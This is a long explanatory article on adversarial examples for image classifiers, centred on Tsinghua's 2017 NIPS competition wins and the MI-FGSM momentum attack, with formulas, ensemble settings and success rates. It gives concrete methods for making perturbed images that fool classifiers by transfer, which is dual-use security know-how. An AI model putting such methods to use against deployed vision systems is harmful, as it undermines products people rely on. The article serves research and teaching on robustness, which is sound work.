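# Tsinghua's 2017 Adversarial-Competition Wins and the Robustness Research That Followed

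## What is an adversarial example, and why does it matter that one can transfer?

In 2017 Google Brain, a research group at Google, ran a contest on attacking and defending image classifiers, the programs that sort photographs into categories such as "panda" or "dogsled". The contest was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences, and had two tracks for attacks and one for defences. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, with members from the groups of Zhu Jun and Hu Xiaolin, took first place in all three. In the following years Zhu's group published more attacks, built benchmarks that measure how well classifiers withstand them, and tested commercial systems, partly through RealAI, a security company that grew out of the university. The wins came before this work but may not have led to it.

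The contest was about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one that a person could hardly see. In one randomly chosen set of photographs, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added so much random noise that the digits were hard to read, and a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

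More than a decade of work on defences has not removed the weakness. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single defence covers every attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a classifier built for robustness whose accuracy drops from 75.0% on clean photographs to 53.6% under a standard set of attacks.

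### How much the attacker may change

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would fool people too, so researchers fix a limit in advance. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one of these numbers may change. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

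‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the expression on the left, the maximum norm, stands for the largest single change anywhere in the image. It puts no limit on how many values change. With ε = 16 the attacker may shift every number in the picture by 16, about 6% of the scale. (The 2026 figures above are for a budget of 4.) The maximum norm is a convenience for research, and a real attacker has no reason to respect it.

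Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the work described here, a classifier chooses among 1,000 categories, so targeted attacks are much harder.

### One step or many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Every classifier of this kind has a loss function J, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make J smaller. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make J larger:

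x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the full budget in that direction.

Suppose a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 250, and the gradient entries are +0.003, −0.00001 and +0.02. With ε = 16, red goes up to 136 and green goes down to 184. Blue would go up to 266, but the maximum is 255, so it stops there. Green moves the full 16 even though its gradient is close to zero.

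Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small shifts matter, starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1, the shift is 1,000. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 3. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. This explanation has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

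The iterative version (I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′₀ = x,  x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each number within ε of its original value. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used α = 1, which meant 20 steps for ε = 16. In the pixel above, red might rise for 12 steps, then fall for 8 because changes to the rest of the image have reversed its gradient, ending at 124. Green falls to 184 after 16 steps, and clipping holds it there. A targeted version of either attack replaces the true label with the desired one and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

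The extra steps make the attack more effective. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images at perturbation budgets from 2 to 32, while an iterative attack that aimed for the label the model ranked lowest succeeded more than 99% of the time.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, which the attacker can compute only with access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and has two main options. A query attack sends images to the target and uses the answers to improve the adversarial example. A transfer attack builds the example on models the attacker does have, then sends it to the target without querying the target first. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*,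 the official report on the 2017 contest, where they call the two cases black box "with probing" and "without probing". Hybrid attacks use queries to train a copy of the target and then attack the copy.

Transfer is worrying because an image made to fool one model may also fool another, even if a company keeps its model secret and limits queries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. When they built targeted examples on four public networks at once, Clarifai gave 76% of them labels unrelated to the picture, compared with 57% for examples built on a single network. Getting the label they wanted was much harder. Clarifai returned something close to it for 18% of the four-network images and 2% of the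 single-network ones. The attack plainly worked, though the numbers are rough because the researchers judged by eye which labels were relevant.

It is odd that adversarial examples transfer at all. Szegedy and colleagues found that they carry over to networks with different designs, and even to networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Goodfellow and colleagues later proposed that models trained for the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. Their results on MNIST gave this some support. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

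On ImageNet, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five networks were almost at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of shared weights. The networks' decision boundaries did line up. A decision boundary here is the edge of the region around an image within which the model still gives the right label. The researchers altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions and mapped where each network's label changed. The edges nearly coincided, so a change that moved the image out of one network's correct region tended to move it out of the others' too. Farther out, the networks gave the image different labels. This would explain why targeted attacks transferred so poorly in the same study, where targeted images made on one network produced the intended label on another at most 4% of the time. A map around one photograph is weak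 evidence for a general rule, though the transfer rates are consistent with it.

Making an adversarial example against several networks at once helps it transfer for a related reason. An image that lies outside the correct-class region of four networks probably also lies outside that of a fifth. When Liu and colleagues made non-targeted examples this way, the network they had left out classified at most 6% of them correctly.

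### The trade-off of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that the strongest white-box attack, run on a substitute model, could transfer poorly. They made adversarial images on Inception v3, a Google network, with ε = 16, and tested them on its successor, Inception v4.

| Attack, built on Inception v3 | Errors by Inception v3 | Errors by Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 65% | 45% |
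| Basic iterative | 78% | 42% |
| Iterative, aimed at the lowest-ranked label | 100% | 27% |

Attacks that did better on the model they were built against did worse on the other one. The last figure is weaker than it looks, since Inception v3 gets about 22% of unaltered photographs wrong and v4 presumably makes errors too. The gap is wider among only the images that fooled v3, where 47% of the FGSM images also fooled v4, compared with 33% and 9% for the two iterative attacks.

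*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), the Tsinghua team's paper on its attack, reports the same pattern. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled that model on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%, while the iterative method's success rates were 100% and 22.8%. The paper attributes the iterative method's weaker transfer to overfitting, which Kurakin and colleagues had also suggested. FGSM takes one big step based on a crude estimate of the loss, and often falls short even on the source model. The iterative method takes many small steps to a peak in the loss that other networks may not share. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) later gave the overfitting explanation some mathematical support.

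In 2017, an attacker with a distortion budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale mostly had to choose between a weak attack that transferred well and a strong one that did not, but there were exceptions. In two of Dong and colleagues' twelve pairings of undefended networks, the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM. Liu and colleagues found that one-step sign attacks transferred worse than a many-step optimisation method, but their images had an average distortion of around 23, more than a budget of 16 allows, so the two findings may both be right for their own conditions.

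### Training on attacks

The defender's best answer was adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. In its ideal form the training looks for the model h that solves

min over h of the average of [ max J(h(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

so that the model does well on the worst version of each training image within the budget. Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, and an actual attack has to stand in for it.

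Kurakin and colleagues were the first to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in every training batch with adversarial ones generated by a one-step attack, which takes little compute. Accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by less than one percentage point. Against the strongest iterative attack, the model's accuracy was only 1.5%. The researchers were somewhat reassured that iterative examples transferred badly, because an attacker without the model's parameters would struggle to use them.

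*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a low loss on one-step adversarial examples doesn't prove a network is robust. The loss surface may instead have become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient points in a useless direction. This is called gradient masking, and it leaves the network's real weaknesses in place. The adversarially trained Inception v3 showed clear signs of it. One-step examples computed from its own gradients (a white-box attack) caused 26.6% errors, but examples from the undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3%, so the attacker did better without access to the model. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient, to escape the sharply curved region, raised the white-box error rate to 64.8%.

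Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, draws some of the training examples from other, fixed networks. The model being trained cannot influence those networks' gradients, so it cannot weaken these examples by changing its own loss surface. The researchers recorded the highest error rate that any of their transfer attacks could cause in a larger network, Inception ResNet v2. It was 44.4% with no defence, 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training and 27.0% with ensemble adversarial training. The network's error rate on clean images was 20.2%. White-box iterative attacks still defeated it, but it was the strongest defence against transfer attacks then known on ImageNet, and it came first of 70 entries in the contest's opening development round.

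Dong and colleagues ran the standard attacks against that same defended network, using adversarial images generated on four undefended networks. FGSM succeeded on 4.8% to 7.5% of images, and the iterative method on 4.1% to 6.2%. Their own attack, MI-FGSM, kept the iterative method's many steps and added momentum, a running record of earlier gradients, in the hope of producing examples that were both strong and transferable.

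## How was the 2017 competition run, and what exactly did the Tsinghua team win?

MI-FGSM suited the 2017 contest because every attack had to work by transfer. Competitors submitted programs without seeing their opponents' programs or testing images on them, and Google Brain then ran every attack against every defence. The contest was one of five in NIPS's first official competition track. Escalera and Weimer (2018), who chaired the track, write in *The NIPS ’17 Competition* that they chose the five from 23 proposals and wanted new problems and datasets. The other four included contests on chatbots and on teaching a simulated human body to run.

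### The team

The official contest report, by Kurakin and colleagues, lists six members of the winning team: Dong Yinpeng, Liao Fangzhou, Liang Ming, Pang Tianyu, Zhu Jun and Hu Xiaolin. It lists all six under Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology, without indicating who belonged to Zhu's group and who to Hu's. They competed as TSAIL, the name of Zhu's machine-learning group.

Dong was between degrees when the contest opened. According to his online CV, he finished his bachelor's degree in June 2017 and started a PhD under Zhu in September.

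Judging by author order on the papers that came out of the contest, Zhu's side may have led the attack and Hu's side the defence. Dong is first author of the attack paper. Liao and Liang share first authorship of the defence paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), and Hu is listed last, as the senior researcher usually is. But author order is weak evidence, and the two efforts overlapped. Dong, Liao, Pang, Zhu and Hu are on both papers, and *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), the programme for the results session, lists Dong, Liao and Pang as speakers for both the winning attack and the winning defence. The attack paper has two authors who were not on the competition team, Su Hang and Li Jianguo.

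### What each entry had to do

An attack program received photographs and returned altered versions. In the targeted track, it also received the label that it had to make the defences give each photograph. A defence received the altered photographs and had to name what was in them.

The organisers announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it at the beginning of July. They held optional test rounds on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, and final entries were due on 1 October. The test rounds used 1,000 images that every team could download. Only the final round counted, and it used 5,000 images that the organisers had kept secret.

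The contest's images may have been easier to classify than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier, and then checked the labels by hand. If they discarded the photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, the remaining ones were all photographs that a standard network could label correctly. That would help to explain why the best defences got more than 90% of the *altered* photographs right, when the strongest published defence of the time mislabelled about a fifth of *unaltered* ImageNet photographs. The contest's percentages are therefore not comparable with the ImageNet figures in research papers.

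The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. (One competing team, writing in the same report, says the budget could be any of the 13 whole numbers from 4 to 16, but the organisers' description lists only these four.) The attack program received the budget along with the images, and the organisers' software reduced any pixel change that exceeded the budget to the limit. A final score therefore averages over small and large budgets, and an attack with a score of 0.78 did not necessarily succeed on 78% of images at a budget of 16.

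Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. The limit constrained attacks that compute gradients repeatedly on several networks. The Tsinghua team's non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds.

For the final round the organisers received 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. If every program had worked, the attacks would have produced 780,000 altered images, and each defence would have had to classify all of them, making about 83 million classifications. Google spread the work over 100 virtual machines and cut the programs off from the outside world while they ran.

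The attacks were black-box by the official report's definition, but the attackers could guess a good deal about the defences. Leading teams on both sides used a handful of trained ImageNet networks that Google and others had published, including the adversarially trained ones. The second-placed defence was one of these public networks with random resizing and padding in front of it, and the Tsinghua team used the same network in building its attack. The attackers had no access to whatever a defender had added, and they could not test images against the defence beforehand.

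### How the points added up

An attack earned one point each time it fooled one defence on one image. A defence earned one point each time it labelled one attack's version of one image correctly. The organisers then divided by the number of points available, so that every score lay between 0 and 1. Let Iₖ be the k-th image, yₖ its true label, tₖ the label that a targeted attack had to produce, N the number of images, D the set of defences and A the set of all attacks, targeted and non-targeted together. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The scores were

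non-targeted attack a: 1/(|D|·N) × Σ(d in D) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

targeted attack a: 1/(|D|·N) × Σ(d in D) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ ]

defence d: 1/(|A|·N) × Σ(a in A) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Suppose a targeted attack is meant to make a defence classify an image of a dogsled as a panda. The defence gets a point if it labels the image "dogsled", and the attack gets one if the label is "panda". Neither gets a point if the label is "ostrich", though in the non-targeted track that would have counted as a success for the attack.

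The published totals show how many opponents counted towards each score. The winning defence had 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164. Dividing the points by the score gives 725,000 trials, or 145 attacks with 5,000 images each. The winning non-targeted attack had 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, which gives 525,000 trials, or 105 defences. The totals for the targeted track also give 105 defences.

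The scoring formulas left out 11 of the 156 attacks and 2 of the 107 defences, probably because of a rule about crashes. A program that crashed or ran out of time on some images still received its own score, with zero points for those images, but the organisers did not use it to score other entries. Without that rule, an attack could have gained points from a defence that crashed. The formulas make no exception for entries from the same team, so the Tsinghua attacks were also scored against the Tsinghua defence.

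### The margins

| Track | Entries | Tsinghua | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 107 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |

The baselines were standard methods that the organisers supplied for comparison. The best one in the defence track was the network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which fell from first place in August to 56th in October. Many teams had improved on the published state of the art in those two months, and the Tsinghua team had improved on it the most.

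The Tsinghua team won the defence competition by a clear margin. Its entry made 33,956 mistakes, 39% fewer than the 55,445 made by the runner-up, iyswim. The difference of 21,489 is more than the total number of images in four attacks, at 5,000 images per attack.

The non-targeted win was close. Sangxia Huang, who competed alone, finished 2,514 points behind Tsinghua, about half the points available from a single defence. Adding or removing one defence from the pool could in principle have reversed their order. The top four attacks were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, too close for their ranking to mean much.

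In the targeted track, where success rates were much lower, the Tsinghua team beat Huang by a comfortable 17,555 points. The winning attack produced the intended label about two times in five, which is still surprisingly high given how badly targeted examples transfer. The team saw no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it attacked commonly used public networks directly. Its score probably depended largely on how many defenders had used those networks.

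### One bad opponent out of 145

After the contest the organisers also worked out a worst-case score for each defence and each non-targeted attack. For a defence it is

1/N × min(a in A) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

which is its accuracy against whichever attack did it the most damage. The worst-case score of an attack is its success rate against whichever defence resisted it best. These numbers had no effect on the ranking, and they look very different from the ones that did.

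| Defence | Rank | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (Tsinghua) | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| erko | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| Ensemble adversarial training (baseline) | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |

The winning defence gave only 592 correct answers out of 5,000 against at least one attack in the pool. The 24th-place entry had the best worst-case score, with at least 2,679 correct answers against every attack.

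A defence could collapse like this and still win because each attack made up only 1/145 of the score. Losing every image to one attack lowered a defence's score by at most 0.7 percentage points. The Tsinghua defence could have lost every image to four more attacks and still finished first.

This system rewarded doing well against the typical entry, which was not very good. FGSM, the one-step method from 2014, came 44th in the non-targeted track, so about half of the non-targeted attacks did no better than a method anyone could copy from a paper. Another 65 of the 156 attacks were targeted, and the organisers describe these as much weaker. A defence could therefore get most of its points against weak attacks, and an attack could do the same against weak defences, since about half of the defences scored below the baseline.

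An average over attacks is the wrong measure for security, because a real attacker uses the attack that works rather than picking one of the 145 at random. On that view, the worst-case result of 0.118 is more informative about the Tsinghua defence than the average of 0.953, which mostly reflects the mix of attacks it was tested against.

However, the worst-case scores do not establish who should have won. A worst-case score depends on a single opponent, so it can change greatly when one entry joins or leaves. More importantly, the organisers had told the teams that they would be ranked by average score. If they had announced a worst-case ranking in July, all the teams, including Tsinghua's, would presumably have built something different.

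Three defensible ways of weighing the non-targeted attack results give three different winners. The Tsinghua attack came first in the official ranking, but its worst-case score was 0.136, meaning that some defence held it to 682 successes in 5,000. Huang's runner-up had the highest worst-case score of any attack, 0.341. One of the participants re-ranked the entries in the style of PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. Here, fooling a strong defence counted for more than fooling a weak one. That put iwiwi first, a team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks that had officially come fourth and had trained a neural network to produce the altered images directly. Preferred Networks took this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the top defences, and suggested that defenders had trouble with it because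 it worked so differently from the others. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, and iwiwi's worst-case score was 0.135, no better than the Tsinghua team's.

The Tsinghua team therefore won on average performance against a large and uneven field, under the same rules as everyone else. I would put most weight on the defence and targeted results, where the margins were wide, and very little on the half-point lead in the non-targeted track.

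### Why hold a contest at all?

The organisers knew about these limits and still preferred a contest to the usual practice, in which researchers test their own attacks and defences. An ordinary classifier is easy to grade by counting its errors on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs. A defence can't be graded on a fixed set of photographs, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, and the defence may then fail against a method that nobody had thought of. When researchers test a new attack, it may succeed only because they set up the rival defence badly.

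In a contest, a defence faces attacks built by other people who want to win. Kurakin and colleagues call this "a useful intermediate form of evaluation", weaker than a mathematical proof of robustness but closer to a real attack than a self-test. The worst-case scores partly support this view. If the Tsinghua team had published its defence with results against only a few standard attacks, readers might never have learned that an existing attack could reduce its score to 12%.

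The contest was still an easier test for defences than a determined attacker would pose, because nobody could tailor an attack to a particular defence. Kurakin later helped run a follow-up contest in which attackers could query their targets. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the report on that contest, describes defending against the generic attacks of 2017 as "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for one specific model. The 2017 report concludes that practical systems may be able to reach a reasonable level of robustness, but only in the black-box case. It also warns that defences which clean up the image first, as the Tsinghua team's did, had failed against attackers who knew about them.

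## How did the winning attacks work?

The Tsinghua team based its entries in both attack tracks on the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). The ordinary iterative attack, I-FGSM, uses only the current gradient to determine which way to move each pixel. MI-FGSM adds the current gradient to a running sum of the earlier ones and uses that sum instead. The idea comes from optimisation, and Dong and colleagues trace it to a 1964 paper by Boris Polyak. People often call it the heavy-ball method, because a heavy ball rolling over rough ground keeps roughly the same direction instead of turning at every bump.

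### The update, step by step

The attack starts from the original image, x′₀ = x, with an empty running sum, g₀ = 0. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss and divides it by its L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. It adds the result to the running sum and then moves every number in the image by a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sum's sign:

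gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)‖₁

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step. If μ is 0, none of it is kept and the attack is I-FGSM. If μ is 1, as in the team's entries, all the normalised gradients so far count equally in the sum. The step size α is ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the steps can never add up to more than the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step moves every pixel value by 1.6.

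Take an "image" that consists of only two numbers, 100 and 150, and suppose that both attacks meet the same three gradients. (In practice they would meet different ones once their images differed.)

| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Running sum, μ = 1 | Image under MI-FGSM | Image under I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.060, −0.020 | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 | 101.6, 148.4 | 101.6, 148.4 |
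| 2 | −0.001, −0.004 | −0.20, −0.80 | +0.55, −1.05 | 103.2, 146.8 | 100.0, 146.8 |
| 3 | −0.003, −0.001 | −0.75, −0.25 | −0.20, −1.30 | 101.6, 145.2 | 98.4, 145.2 |

At step 2 the gradient for the first number turns negative, so I-FGSM lowers the number and cancels its change from step 1. Under MI-FGSM the sum is still +0.55, so the number goes up again. It starts to come down at step 3, when the gradient is still negative and the sum turns negative too. Momentum delays a reversal until enough gradients have the new sign. With a decay factor of 0.2, the sum at step 2 would have been 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, and the first number would have come down at once.

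The example also shows why the attack normalises gradients. The entries of the first gradient are 16 times larger in total than those of the second. If the attack had summed the raw gradients, the first would have dominated, and the first number would still have been rising at step 3. Dong and colleagues included the division because they noticed that gradients varied widely in size between steps.

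### What momentum added

To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, that all seven of their test networks labelled correctly. Every error therefore came from the attack. Four of the networks had no defence, and the other three had gone through ensemble adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 16, with 10 steps and a decay factor of 1. These are the success rates for adversarial images made on Inception v3:

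| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception ResNet v2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

MI-FGSM fooled the network its images were made on as often as I-FGSM did, and it fooled Inception v4 more than twice as often. The pattern held for the other source networks. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all twelve pairings of one undefended network with another, and it at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate in ten. But MI-FGSM images made on a single network fooled each defended network at most 26.1% of the time.

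The attack's success depends heavily on the decay factor. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and success on the other networks peaked at about 1. Above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) similarly found that 1.0 or 1.2 worked best, using 10,000 images and a different set of networks.

The team also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. With one step, all three attacks are identical, since there are no earlier gradients to add up. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks fell steadily, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

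Later tests found less benefit from momentum. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) made images on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3, using up to 20 steps. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% at 20, and MI-FGSM's also eventually declined. At the standard 10 steps, MI-FGSM reached 36.3%, no better than I-FGSM after two. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the settings raised I-FGSM's average success from 36.1% to 51.6% but MI-FGSM's only from 55.6% to 56.7%, which cut momentum's lead from about 20 percentage points to 5. They point out that later papers adopted the 10-step setting from the MI-FGSM paper, so a good part of momentum's reputation comes from a default that favors it.

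Momentum was more than a matter of tuning. An attack that stops after one or two steps is weaker against the networks used to build it, as FGSM's 72.3% in the table shows. A contest entry needed to do well on both known and unknown networks, and MI-FGSM could do so with the same settings.

### Attacking several networks at once

The other half of the method was to build each image against several networks together. Liu and colleagues had done this in 2016 by averaging the networks' predicted probabilities. The Tsinghua team averaged their logits, the raw scores that a network gives each category before it converts them into probabilities. For K networks with logits lₖ(x) and weights wₖ that add up to 1, the combined logits and the loss are

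l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

J(x, y) = −log [ softmax(l(x)) for label y ]

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The attack then treats the combination as one large network.

Dong and colleagues explain the choice to average logits only briefly, saying that logits carry finer detail about each network's output. To see one way this can matter, suppose there are two categories, and network A gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% while network B gives it 50%. If the attacker averages the probabilities, a small change in B's scores affects the loss about 2,500 times as much as the same change in A's. If the attacker averages the two networks' losses, the ratio is about 5,000. Either way, A has almost no influence on the attack, even though it is the network the attacker most needs to work on. If the attacker averages the logits, the same change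 in scores has the same effect in either network.

The team tested this by building images on three of the undefended networks and trying them on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Logits also came first for the other three held-out networks, where success ranged from 69.6% to 81.2%. The advantage over averaged probabilities was between 2.6 and 4.6 points, so it was real but modest. Using several networks in the first place mattered far more, as the success rates on Inception v3 show:

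| | Built on Inception ResNet v2 alone | Built on three networks, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 37.8% | 72.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 69.8% | 87.9% |

Momentum alone and the ensemble alone each gave a gain of more than 30 points, and the two together did better than either.

Networks with ensemble adversarial training were much harder to fool. The team built images on six networks, using 20 steps, and tested them on the seventh. MI-FGSM fooled the two defended versions of Inception v3 on 37.6% and 40.3% of images, and the defended Inception ResNet v2 on 23.3%. These rates were at least double I-FGSM's, and Dong and colleagues say they were the first to show that such networks were vulnerable to black-box attack. But the test was fairly easy for the attacker, because the six source networks always included the other two defended ones. The two defended Inception v3 networks share a design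 and differ mainly in which outside networks supplied their adversarial training images, so an image built to fool one is more likely to fool the other.

### The non-targeted entry

The non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for 10 steps on eight networks with averaged logits. These were the seven from the experiments plus the Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training, which got a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The paper lists the ResNet as the 152-layer version, but the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues lists it as the 101-layer version. The discrepancy probably matters little to how well the attack worked, because it affects only one of the eight networks.

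It is unclear how much momentum contributed to the win. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, finished half a percentage point behind with an attack that, as described in the contest report, did not use momentum. Huang also took repeated sign steps against an ensemble, but averaged the gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image, slightly rotated or stretched. Huang also dropped networks from the ensemble at later steps, because the attack usually fooled undefended ones within three or four steps.

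In Huang's tests, with a budget of 16, the images fooled the two defended Inception v3 networks 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. MI-FGSM fooled them 37.6% and 40.3% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable. Huang used photographs that the ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly, so the defended networks may have misclassified some of them without any attack. But Huang also kept both defended networks out of the ensemble, which makes transfer harder. Momentum and random distortion were probably both good ways to make attacks transfer in 2017, with random distortion at least as good against defended networks.

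### The targeted entry

For targeted attacks the team changed the update. According to the contest report it was

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y*) / std(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y*))

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ − α · Clip[−2, 2]( round(gₜ₊₁) )

where y* is the label that the attack has to produce and std is the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. Rounding gives each number in the image five possible moves instead of two. If its entry in the running sum is 0.3, it stays where it is, and if the entry is 1.7, it moves a double step. The team's reason was that this gave the attack more options than the sign alone. (The paper describes a targeted version that still uses the sign, though it also says that its method won both tracks.)

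The choice of networks is more revealing than the formula. Because its targeted images did not transfer, the team prepared two versions aimed at commonly used public networks:

| Budget | Networks and weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Inception v3 (1/3), defended Inception ResNet v2 (2/3) | 40 |
| 8 or more | Inception v3 (4/11), defended Inception ResNet v2 (4/11), three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 (1/11 each) | 20 |

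The team used the two-network version only on batches with a budget of 4, the smallest in the contest. At that size, it apparently preferred to concentrate the attack on two likely networks rather than spread it over five. It gave twice as much weight to the defended Inception ResNet v2, the strongest public defence, as to the undefended Inception v3.

In practice this was a white-box attack on the team's best guess about what the defences contained. The paper's targeted results support this. Dong and colleagues raised the budget to 48, three times the contest's maximum, and used six networks at once to build the images. MI-FGSM produced the intended label on a held-out undefended network 11.4% to 17.6% of the time, and on a held-out defended one less than 1% of the time. An attack that transferred this poorly could hardly have scored 0.402 at smaller budgets unless many of the defences closely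 resembled the networks used to build it.

Other teams had the same trouble. FatFingers, which came third in the track, found that targeted images made on one network almost never produced the intended label on another. Huang concluded that targeted attacks did not transfer well, and that random distortion made them much less effective even on the networks under attack. Every targeted attack in the final had a worst-case score of zero, so each faced at least one defence that never gave its intended label.

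The targeted win is therefore good evidence that the team could optimise well against known networks and predict what its opponents would do, but it isn't evidence that momentum made targeted attacks transfer. The result is still relevant to security, because a real attacker can also guess which public network a product was built on and optimise against it.

### Why does momentum help?

Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum helps an attack escape from poor local maxima. A local maximum is a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby, and "poor" means that other networks don't share it. Liu and colleagues had seen small pockets in their maps of decision boundaries where only one network misclassified the image. I-FGSM climbs the loss greedily and can end up in such a pocket, but momentum might carry the image past it.

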